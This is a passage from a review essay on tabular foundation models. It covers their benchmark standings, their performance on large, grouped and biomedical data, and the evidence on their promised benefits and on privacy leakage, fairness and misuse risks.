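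This is hard to explain with the theory of averaging over programs, since a table of digits can hardly cover the relations found in housing data. Shaheen and colleagues suggest the models instead learn a general skill of finding the labelled rows most relevant to a new case and combining their labels. TabPFN-3's last stage does this explicitly. The two accounts may be compatible, because a good method of combining labels from relevant rows could also approximate the average over programs.

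Tables share little content, as the sceptics said, but pretraining works anyway because methods for finding patterns carry over from one table to another. Van Breugel and van der Schaar were right that pretrained models could overtake tree-based ones, but this didn't require the broad collection of real data they had emphasised. Shaheen and colleagues also found that a table from the same field as the test data was no more useful for training than one from another field.

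That finding is limited because the networks in the experiment take only numbers, without column names, so they couldn't have applied medical knowledge to a medical table. Artificial tables can't supply such knowledge either. A model trained on them may learn more from a hospital's forty patients than boosted trees do, but it has learned nothing about smoking from other hospitals. Real tables with meaningful column names still seem necessary for learning that kind of knowledge and for zero-shot generation, at which LaTable failed.

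### TabArena

TabArena's 51 real datasets have between 748 and 150,000 rows and come from ten fields, including finance and healthcare, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). The benchmark gives a random forest with default settings an Elo rating of 1,000. A method rated *d* points above another should win a fraction 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) of their comparisons.

Cheng and colleagues report the standings as of October 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries. The last column below shows how much a method's error would fall, on average, if the user switched to the best method for each dataset.

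| Place | Method | Training data | Elo | Possible cut in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | TabFM | Artificial tables | 1,781 | 6.6% |
| 16 | TabICLv2 | Artificial tables | 1,561 | 12.5% |
| 18 | TabDPT | Real tables | 1,517 | 14.2% |
| 25 | LightGBM, tuned and combined | The table in question | 1,411 | 17.1% |
| 36 | XGBoost, tuned and combined | The table in question | 1,359 | 17.8% |

The Elo ratings imply that TabFM should beat tuned LightGBM in 89% of comparisons. The difference in accuracy is smaller than that suggests, because Elo reflects only how often a model wins, not by how much. Still, LightGBM's users could cut their error by about a sixth on average if they chose the best method for each dataset. TabDPT's ranking shows that training on real tables also beats tuned trees, though this approach has not produced the leading models.

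The lead changes quickly. In September, Prior Labs reported that its new model ranked first. By November 16, according to *Seldon TFM family*, the top four of 109 entries included LimiX-2 with 1,998 points, Nvidia's Kumo-Tabular with 1,971 and, in fourth place, Neuralk-AI's own Seldon with 1,904. Seldon's margin of error overlaps with those of the three entries above it, so the order of the top four means little.

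The people who run TabArena also build some of the competing models. Of its four maintainers, two are affiliated with Prior Labs and another co-wrote TabICLv2. But the benchmark's code is public, and models from outside both groups held at least three of the top four places in November. Models trained only on artificial tables avoid TabuLa-8B's contamination problem, but their developers can still adjust those tables until their scores on a familiar benchmark improve.

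### Large tables and unfamiliar groups

TabArena splits its datasets at random, so the test rows resemble the training rows. Real uses are often harder. A bank has to predict next year's defaults from this year's loans, and a hospital may want to use a model trained on other hospitals' patients. In June 2026, *Beyond IID* introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark that includes such cases. Its 142 datasets were chosen by hand from 1,128 candidates. The paper compared three pretrained models, run as released, with eight conventional ones, which were also tuned and combined.

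At least one pretrained model significantly beat every conventional model on half of the datasets, and matched the best of them on another fifth. Conventional models clearly won on the remaining 42. Once the researchers controlled for table size, the pretrained models had only two statistically significant weaknesses. They were weak on tables with more than 100,000 training rows and on data split by group, where the test rows come from, for example, a hospital absent from training. They had also seemed weak on tables with many columns and on data ordered in time, but many of those tables were also very large.

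Two of the three pretrained models never ran on the largest tables and were assigned a random forest's score there. This doesn't explain the weakness, because TabPFN-3, which can run on those tables, also fell far behind when the researchers added it. A month earlier, Prior Labs had reported the opposite result from its own tests on 13 datasets with 100,000 to a million training rows, where TabPFN-3 beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours. Those datasets had at most 200 columns, and the tests compared TabPFN-3 mainly with trees, whereas BeyondArena includes strong neural networks trained on one table at a time. Several of the *Beyond IID* researchers work at Prior Labs, which makes their unfavourable result more credible.

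Prior Labs then adjusted its artificial tables to include more wide tables and more cases where the test rows come from a new group. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported first place overall on BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks still led on large datasets and on time-ordered and grouped data, but the new model matched the best conventional methods on time-ordered and grouped tables of up to 100,000 rows. Prior Labs ran these tests itself, after improving the model with its weak spots on the benchmark in mind.

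Tree-based models have also done better against pretrained models on BeyondArena than on TabArena. In the October standings that Cheng and colleagues give, TabFM led tuned LightGBM by 370 points on TabArena and 124 on BeyondArena, so its expected share of wins falls from 89% to 67%.

### Biomedical tables

The advantage of pretrained models is less clear in medicine, one of the fields van Breugel and van der Schaar most wanted to help. In *TabBioMed*, Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on 94 public datasets, ranging from patient records to gene and protein measurements. Some of these researchers had helped build two of the models, iLTM and HyperFast, and neither came first overall.

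Pretrained models were the strongest family, and TabICLv2 had the best average rank, 8.0 among the 21 models that could attempt every dataset. TabM, a neural network trained on each table separately, had 8.2, and the boosted-tree method CatBoost had 9.1. Differences between any two of the top ten models, which also included LightGBM, were not statistically significant. TabICLv2 typically took 24 seconds to predict a thousand rows and CatBoost took 0.05 seconds, a difference that matters to a hospital that needs many predictions on ordinary computers. Mateo-Bernadó and colleagues didn't test LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular or TabPFN-3.5, so the newest models may have a clearer lead.

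TabBench-Bio, a separate benchmark of 46 biomedical datasets, includes some of those models and allows at most 100 training rows per dataset. That is close to the small-hospital case in which van Breugel and van der Schaar expected pretraining to help most. *Seldon TFM family* reports that Kumo-Tabular led the November standings with 1,240 Elo points, against 1,000 for a random forest with default settings. With that lead, it should win about 80% of comparisons with the forest, but an untuned forest is a weaker opponent than the tuned trees on the other leaderboards.

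## The promised benefits and the risks

Van Breugel and van der Schaar distinguish between direct and indirect uses of a large tabular model. For example, a hospital might have records of 200 patients, 12 of whom had a rare complication. In direct use, the hospital gives the model these records, as context or for fine-tuning, and the model predicts which new patients will have the complication. In indirect use, the model generates new records that imitate the real ones, and the hospital trains another model, such as XGBoost, on the enlarged dataset.

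Direct use is simpler, and the hospital can judge it by checking the predictions. Indirect use lets the hospital generate a hundred extra synthetic patients with the complication. The hospital can also give a synthetic copy of its records to outsiders who aren't allowed to see the originals, so they can analyse it with their usual tools. But nobody can easily tell whether the synthetic rows are any good before training a model on them. A generator that has learned nothing relevant from other data can only produce variations on the same 12 cases.

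Most of the progress since 2024 has been in direct use. Li, Jiang and Ye (2026), in *TabGift*, call generation "relatively underexplored". They note that it is difficult because a generator must learn how all the columns vary together, and people mostly want synthetic rows when they have few real ones to learn from. TabGift is a generator pretrained on artificial tables and then on 72 real datasets. Li and colleagues report that, when given between 16 and 512 rows from each of 18 other datasets, it produced better synthetic data than established generators, especially when rows were few.

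### Small and underrepresented groups

Van Breugel and van der Schaar expected pretrained models to need fewer examples of a group, and so to serve minorities and poorly studied populations better. Some evidence supports this for small datasets. *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction* (2026) compares such models with FLIC, a form of logistic regression suited to small samples, on simulated patients whose true risk is known. Each foundation model was clearly better than FLIC in a quarter to two-fifths of the settings, mostly those with few patients and many predictors, and clearly worse in none. But even with 3,000 patients, neither the foundation models nor the older ones reliably gave well-calibrated risks.

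Small groups within a larger dataset are a harder case. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026), TabPFN scored 79.6 on average but 66.8 in the worst case. The better of two adaptation methods raised the worst-case score to 77.2 and left the average almost unchanged. Adaptation therefore seems able to fix a weakness that remained after pretraining.

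In *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026) tested the effect of partly missing groups by removing 70% of the rows from particular subgroups, such as women with long working hours in a US income dataset. They measured the demographic parity gap, which is the difference between groups in how often a model predicts the favourable outcome. On the income data, the gap rose from 0.16 to 0.23 for TabPFN and from 0.12 to 0.16 for a random forest. Results on three other datasets were mixed, and Liu and colleagues conclude that causal pre-training does little to make up for missing people.

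The position paper's remedy was to generate rows for the missing group, which that experiment didn't try. In *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) tried something related by giving TabPFN equal numbers of examples from each group, but fairness improved only marginally. They balanced the groups by discarding rows from the majority, so the model got no new information about the minority. Generated rows could do more if the generator drew on other data about the group.

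### Conditions absent from the data

Van Breugel and van der Schaar also wanted to simulate settings that nobody has recorded, so that developers could test a model before using it there. Suppose a hospital wants to know how its risk model would perform in a town with an older population. If only the mix of ages differs, the hospital can give its own older patients more weight in the test. If the relation between age and risk differs too, perhaps because of a new drug, the hospital's records won't show the change, and the simulator would need other data to reproduce it.

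That second case is where a large tabular model would be valuable, but it is difficult, as LaTable's poor zero-shot results suggest. Pretraining also hasn't solved the related problem of prediction under changed conditions. In the clinical study, a shift in the share of patients with the predicted event caused errors in every model, although recalibrating on local patients largely removed them. *The Current Generation of Tabular Foundation Models* (Kurashkin, Tynchenko and colleagues, 2026), a review of 98 studies, lists both generation quality and robustness to shifting features among the open problems.

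### Merging studies and linking datasets

A meta-analysis pools the results of several studies to get a more reliable answer than any one of them gives. Much of the work is clerical, because studies may record blood pressure in different units or use different names for the same column. Van Breugel and van der Schaar think a large tabular model could reconcile these differences automatically.

Models that read column names can already do part of this. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* gives the example of matching "serum creatinine" with "creatinine level". Matching names is easier than reconciling different measurements. If one study recorded cigarettes per day and another recorded only whether people smoked, no model can recover the missing counts. Pooling also doesn't correct for unfavourable studies that were never published, a bias that van Breugel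 and van der Schaar mention. They offer no experiment on meta-analysis, so their case for this benefit relies on its being plausible.

Van der Schaar and van Breugel hoped to link tables from different sciences. One of their examples, adding a GDP column to a table of countries, is a lookup that an ordinary database can do once somebody has found the right source. They also suggest, much more ambitiously, that a model could relate A to C using one table with A and B and another with B and C. A worked example shows how much the two tables leave undetermined about that relationship.

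Suppose one table contains schooling (A) and income (B), with a correlation of 0.8, and another contains income and a health score (C), with a correlation of 0.6. Put each variable on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and split A and C into a part that follows income and a remainder that doesn't:

A = 0.8B + 0.6U

C = 0.6B + 0.8V

U and V are the remainders, also with standard deviation 1. The correlation between A and C is then

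r(A, C) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 × r(U, V) = 0.48 + 0.48 × r(U, V)

Neither table contains both U and V, so r(U, V) could be anything from −1 to 1, and the correlation between schooling and health could be anything from 0 to 0.96. A model that assumed income explained the whole connection would estimate 0.48. A better estimate would require information on whether educated people are healthier than others with the same income. More rows of the same two tables wouldn't provide that information, and neither would a general skill at finding patterns.

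### Privacy and its price

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can affect what an analysis releases. Let D and D′ be two versions of a dataset that differ in one person's row, and let M be a procedure that includes some randomness. M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

ε is the privacy budget, and δ is a tiny allowance for the guarantee to fail. With ε = 1, changing one person's row can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, ignoring δ. With ε = 10, the factor is about 22,000, which is a weak guarantee. Each further release from the same data uses more of the budget.

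Analysts usually provide this protection by adding random noise. Suppose a hospital publishes its average length of stay, counting no stay as longer than 30 days. With 40 patients, changing one row can move the average by up to 0.75 days. With 4,000 patients, it can move the average by at most 0.0075 days, so the small hospital needs a hundred times as much noise for the same protection. Van Breugel and van der Schaar argue that a model pretrained on open data needs to learn less from the private rows and can therefore use less of the privacy budget. They expected small groups, which lose the most accuracy to noise, to gain most.

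Alrawajfeh, Diaconu and colleagues (2026) provide good support for this in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, although they pretrained their model, PrivTab, on artificial tables rather than open real ones. PrivTab compresses the private rows into a fixed-size summary, caps how much each row can contribute and adds noise. Later predictions rely only on that summary, so they use no more of the privacy budget. On 33 TabArena datasets, PrivTab beat a private logistic regression and a private neural network under moderate to strong privacy. Its lead over the neural network was largest on small datasets, as the argument predicts, and vanished when the privacy requirement was weak. The guarantee assumes one row per person, which is a serious restriction for hospitals with returning patients.

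Protecting an existing model reduces accuracy more. In *TabPATE*, Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026) split the private rows among several copies of TabPFN and had the copies vote on labels for made-up rows, with noise added to the votes. They used these labelled rows in place of the private ones. Averaged over five datasets, balanced accuracy, which is 50% for guessing, fell from 76.7% without protection to 71.2% at ε = 10 and 55.6% at ε = 1. A method that also used public, unlabelled records from the same population reached 61.3% at ε = 1. That fits the idea that public data improves accuracy for a given privacy budget, though at ε = 10 the same method did slightly worse than TabPATE.

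### What leaks without protection

Ordinary in-context models offer no such guarantee, and they take the private rows as input when they predict. Anyone who can query the model may be able to work out whether a particular person's record is among those rows, which is called membership inference. This matters when being in the dataset is itself revealing, as it is for patients of an HIV clinic. Van Breugel and van der Schaar had published an attack of this kind on synthetic data in 2023.

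Wahdany and colleagues found that an attacker who sees TabPFN's probabilities can identify 9.9% of the records in its context while wrongly flagging 1% of the records outside it. If the attacker can also add rows to the context, the share rises to 75.4%. Alrawajfeh and colleagues looked for the most exposed record in a maternal health dataset. When they attacked TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, they could tell with nearly 100% accuracy whether that record was present. Most records are less exposed.

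Synthetic copies can also leak information. Byun, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Risk In Context*, gave seven generators 32, 64 or 128 rows from each of 35 real tables. They ran 13 different attacks on the generated rows and recorded the most successful one each time. An AUC of 0.5 means the attacker is guessing, and the last column again shows results at a 1% false alarm rate.

| Generator | How it works | Attack AUC | Records identified |
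|---|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | Blends similar real rows | 0.831 | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Language model | 0.667 | 18.1% |
| TVAE | Trained on the given rows | 0.627 | 6.1% |
| TabPFN v2 | Tabular foundation model | 0.620 | 6.0% |
| TabDiff | Trained on the given rows | 0.600 | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Language model | 0.587 | 5.4% |
| CTGAN | Trained on the given rows | 0.580 | 4.2% |

Byun and colleagues conclude that foundation models are among the riskier generators, with Llama up to 54 percentage points worse than the safest neural generator. On average the gaps are smaller, with Llama 14 points riskier than CTGAN and TabPFN about level with TVAE, which has no pretraining. So TabPFN's synthetic copies don't seem to leak more than usual, but they also don't show the better trade-off that van Breugel and van der Schaar hoped for.

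A further experiment shows a conflict between two of the promised benefits, privacy and better representation of unusual patients. On the four datasets that leaked most, Llama leaked less when it worked in batches of ten rows. The attack AUC fell from 0.814 to 0.702 overall, and from 0.979 to 0.740 for rows with rare values. But the score for reproducing correlations between columns fell from 0.232 to 0.036. Byun and colleagues attribute the gain in privacy almost entirely to the generator producing fewer rare values, so unusual patients were safer because the synthetic data represented them less.

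Private data can also end up in a model's weights. A model pretrained only on artificial tables has seen no real records, but a company may later fine-tune it on some. In *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning*, Capano and Böhler (2026) fine-tuned SAP's ConTextTab in ways chosen to make memorisation likely, and detected moderate signs of it in eight of ten tasks. The signs largely vanished under more realistic training. For now, the rows a user supplies as context look like the bigger privacy risk.

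### Bias

Van Breugel and van der Schaar warn that tables can be biased even when they record facts, because somebody chose what to measure and whom to include. They cite the Boston Housing dataset, long a standard teaching example, which contains a discriminatory feature. They fear that a model trained on millions of such tables would copy or worsen their biases.

The leading models mostly avoided that route by training on artificial tables, but bias still enters through the user's own data. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) tested models on 120 prediction tasks from US census surveys and 12 from other sources. TabPFN-2.5 and TabICLv2 were the most accurate and among the least fair, while older methods such as XGBoost were less accurate and similarly unfair. In the 2025 study of the same problem, TabDPT, which trained on real tables, was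 often at least as fair as models trained on artificial ones. This suggests that the examples in the context affect fairness more than the pretraining data does.

How unfair a model appears depends partly on the measure. If 30% of men and 15% of women in a dataset have high incomes, a perfect predictor has a demographic parity gap of 15 points, so greater accuracy can widen the gap. Equalized odds avoids this by comparing people with the same true outcome, so a perfect predictor has no gap. The two leading models did badly on equalized odds as well.

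A strong model can even make a common method for reducing bias ineffective. The method adjusts every other column to remove its correlation with a sensitive attribute such as sex. When Kenfack and colleagues applied it in 2025, TabPFN could reconstruct the attribute from the adjustments with up to 100% accuracy, and on one income dataset the parity gap nearly doubled. Choosing context rows from which sex or race is hard to predict worked much better. On the Adult income dataset, this cut TabPFN's gap from 17.0 to 5.5 points, while accuracy fell from 85.7% to 82.1%.

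Developers can also build fairness into pretraining. The 2026 study did so by treating a random column of each artificial table as sensitive and penalising the network whenever its internal representation revealed that column. Compared with the strongest ordinary foundation model, this improved the fairness measures by 32–75% and reduced accuracy by 2–11%. A bank or hospital would still have to decide which column to protect and how much accuracy to give up.

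### The comparison with language models

Van Breugel and van der Schaar end their paper by comparing the likely impact of large tabular models with that of language models. They concede that language models will matter more to the public and to business, and expect tabular models to be useful in data-heavy fields such as finance and government. They expect tabular models to have more impact in science, since tables are probably its most common form of data and language models handle numbers poorly. That contrast has weakened now that language-model agents can call a tabular model as a tool. They do not say which would do more public good. Language models could help with teaching, medicine and law, and tabular models with fairer data, privacy and reproducible research.

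They also think tabular models carry less risk of deliberate misuse, for two reasons. People who publish a dataset usually have to identify themselves, so others can trace it to a person and an institution. And anyone can already invent a table by hand, whereas making a convincing fake photograph used to take skill.

Traceability helps expose fraud, but it doesn't reliably prevent it. In May 2020, in a case that didn't involve AI, *The Lancet* published a study of hydroxychloroquine as a Covid treatment, based on hospital records that the company Surgisphere said it had collected. Although the authors and the company were named, the paper led the World Health Organization to pause part of a trial. *The Lancet* retracted it within two weeks, after Surgisphere refused to let independent auditors see the data.

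Crude fake tables are already easy to make, but a convincing one needs plausible relations among all its columns, which are hard to invent by hand and which a good generator produces. In 2023, Italian eye researchers reported in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that they had used GPT-4 to create a fake clinical dataset favouring one operation over another. Specialists who examined it for *Nature* found clear signs of fabrication, but a better generator might leave fewer. The risk is greater because, as van Breugel and van der Schaar themselves observe, people can't judge a table by eye. Tabular models probably pose less danger than fake video or mass-produced text, because a fake dataset needs a paper or report around it before it can mislead many people. Editors and reviewers can protect readers by insisting on seeing where the data came from.

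Van Breugel and van der Schaar don't claim that tabular foundation models are less likely than language models to cause unintended harm. Developers of both struggle to guarantee that a model is unbiased and reliable, and that it won't reproduce private or copyrighted material.
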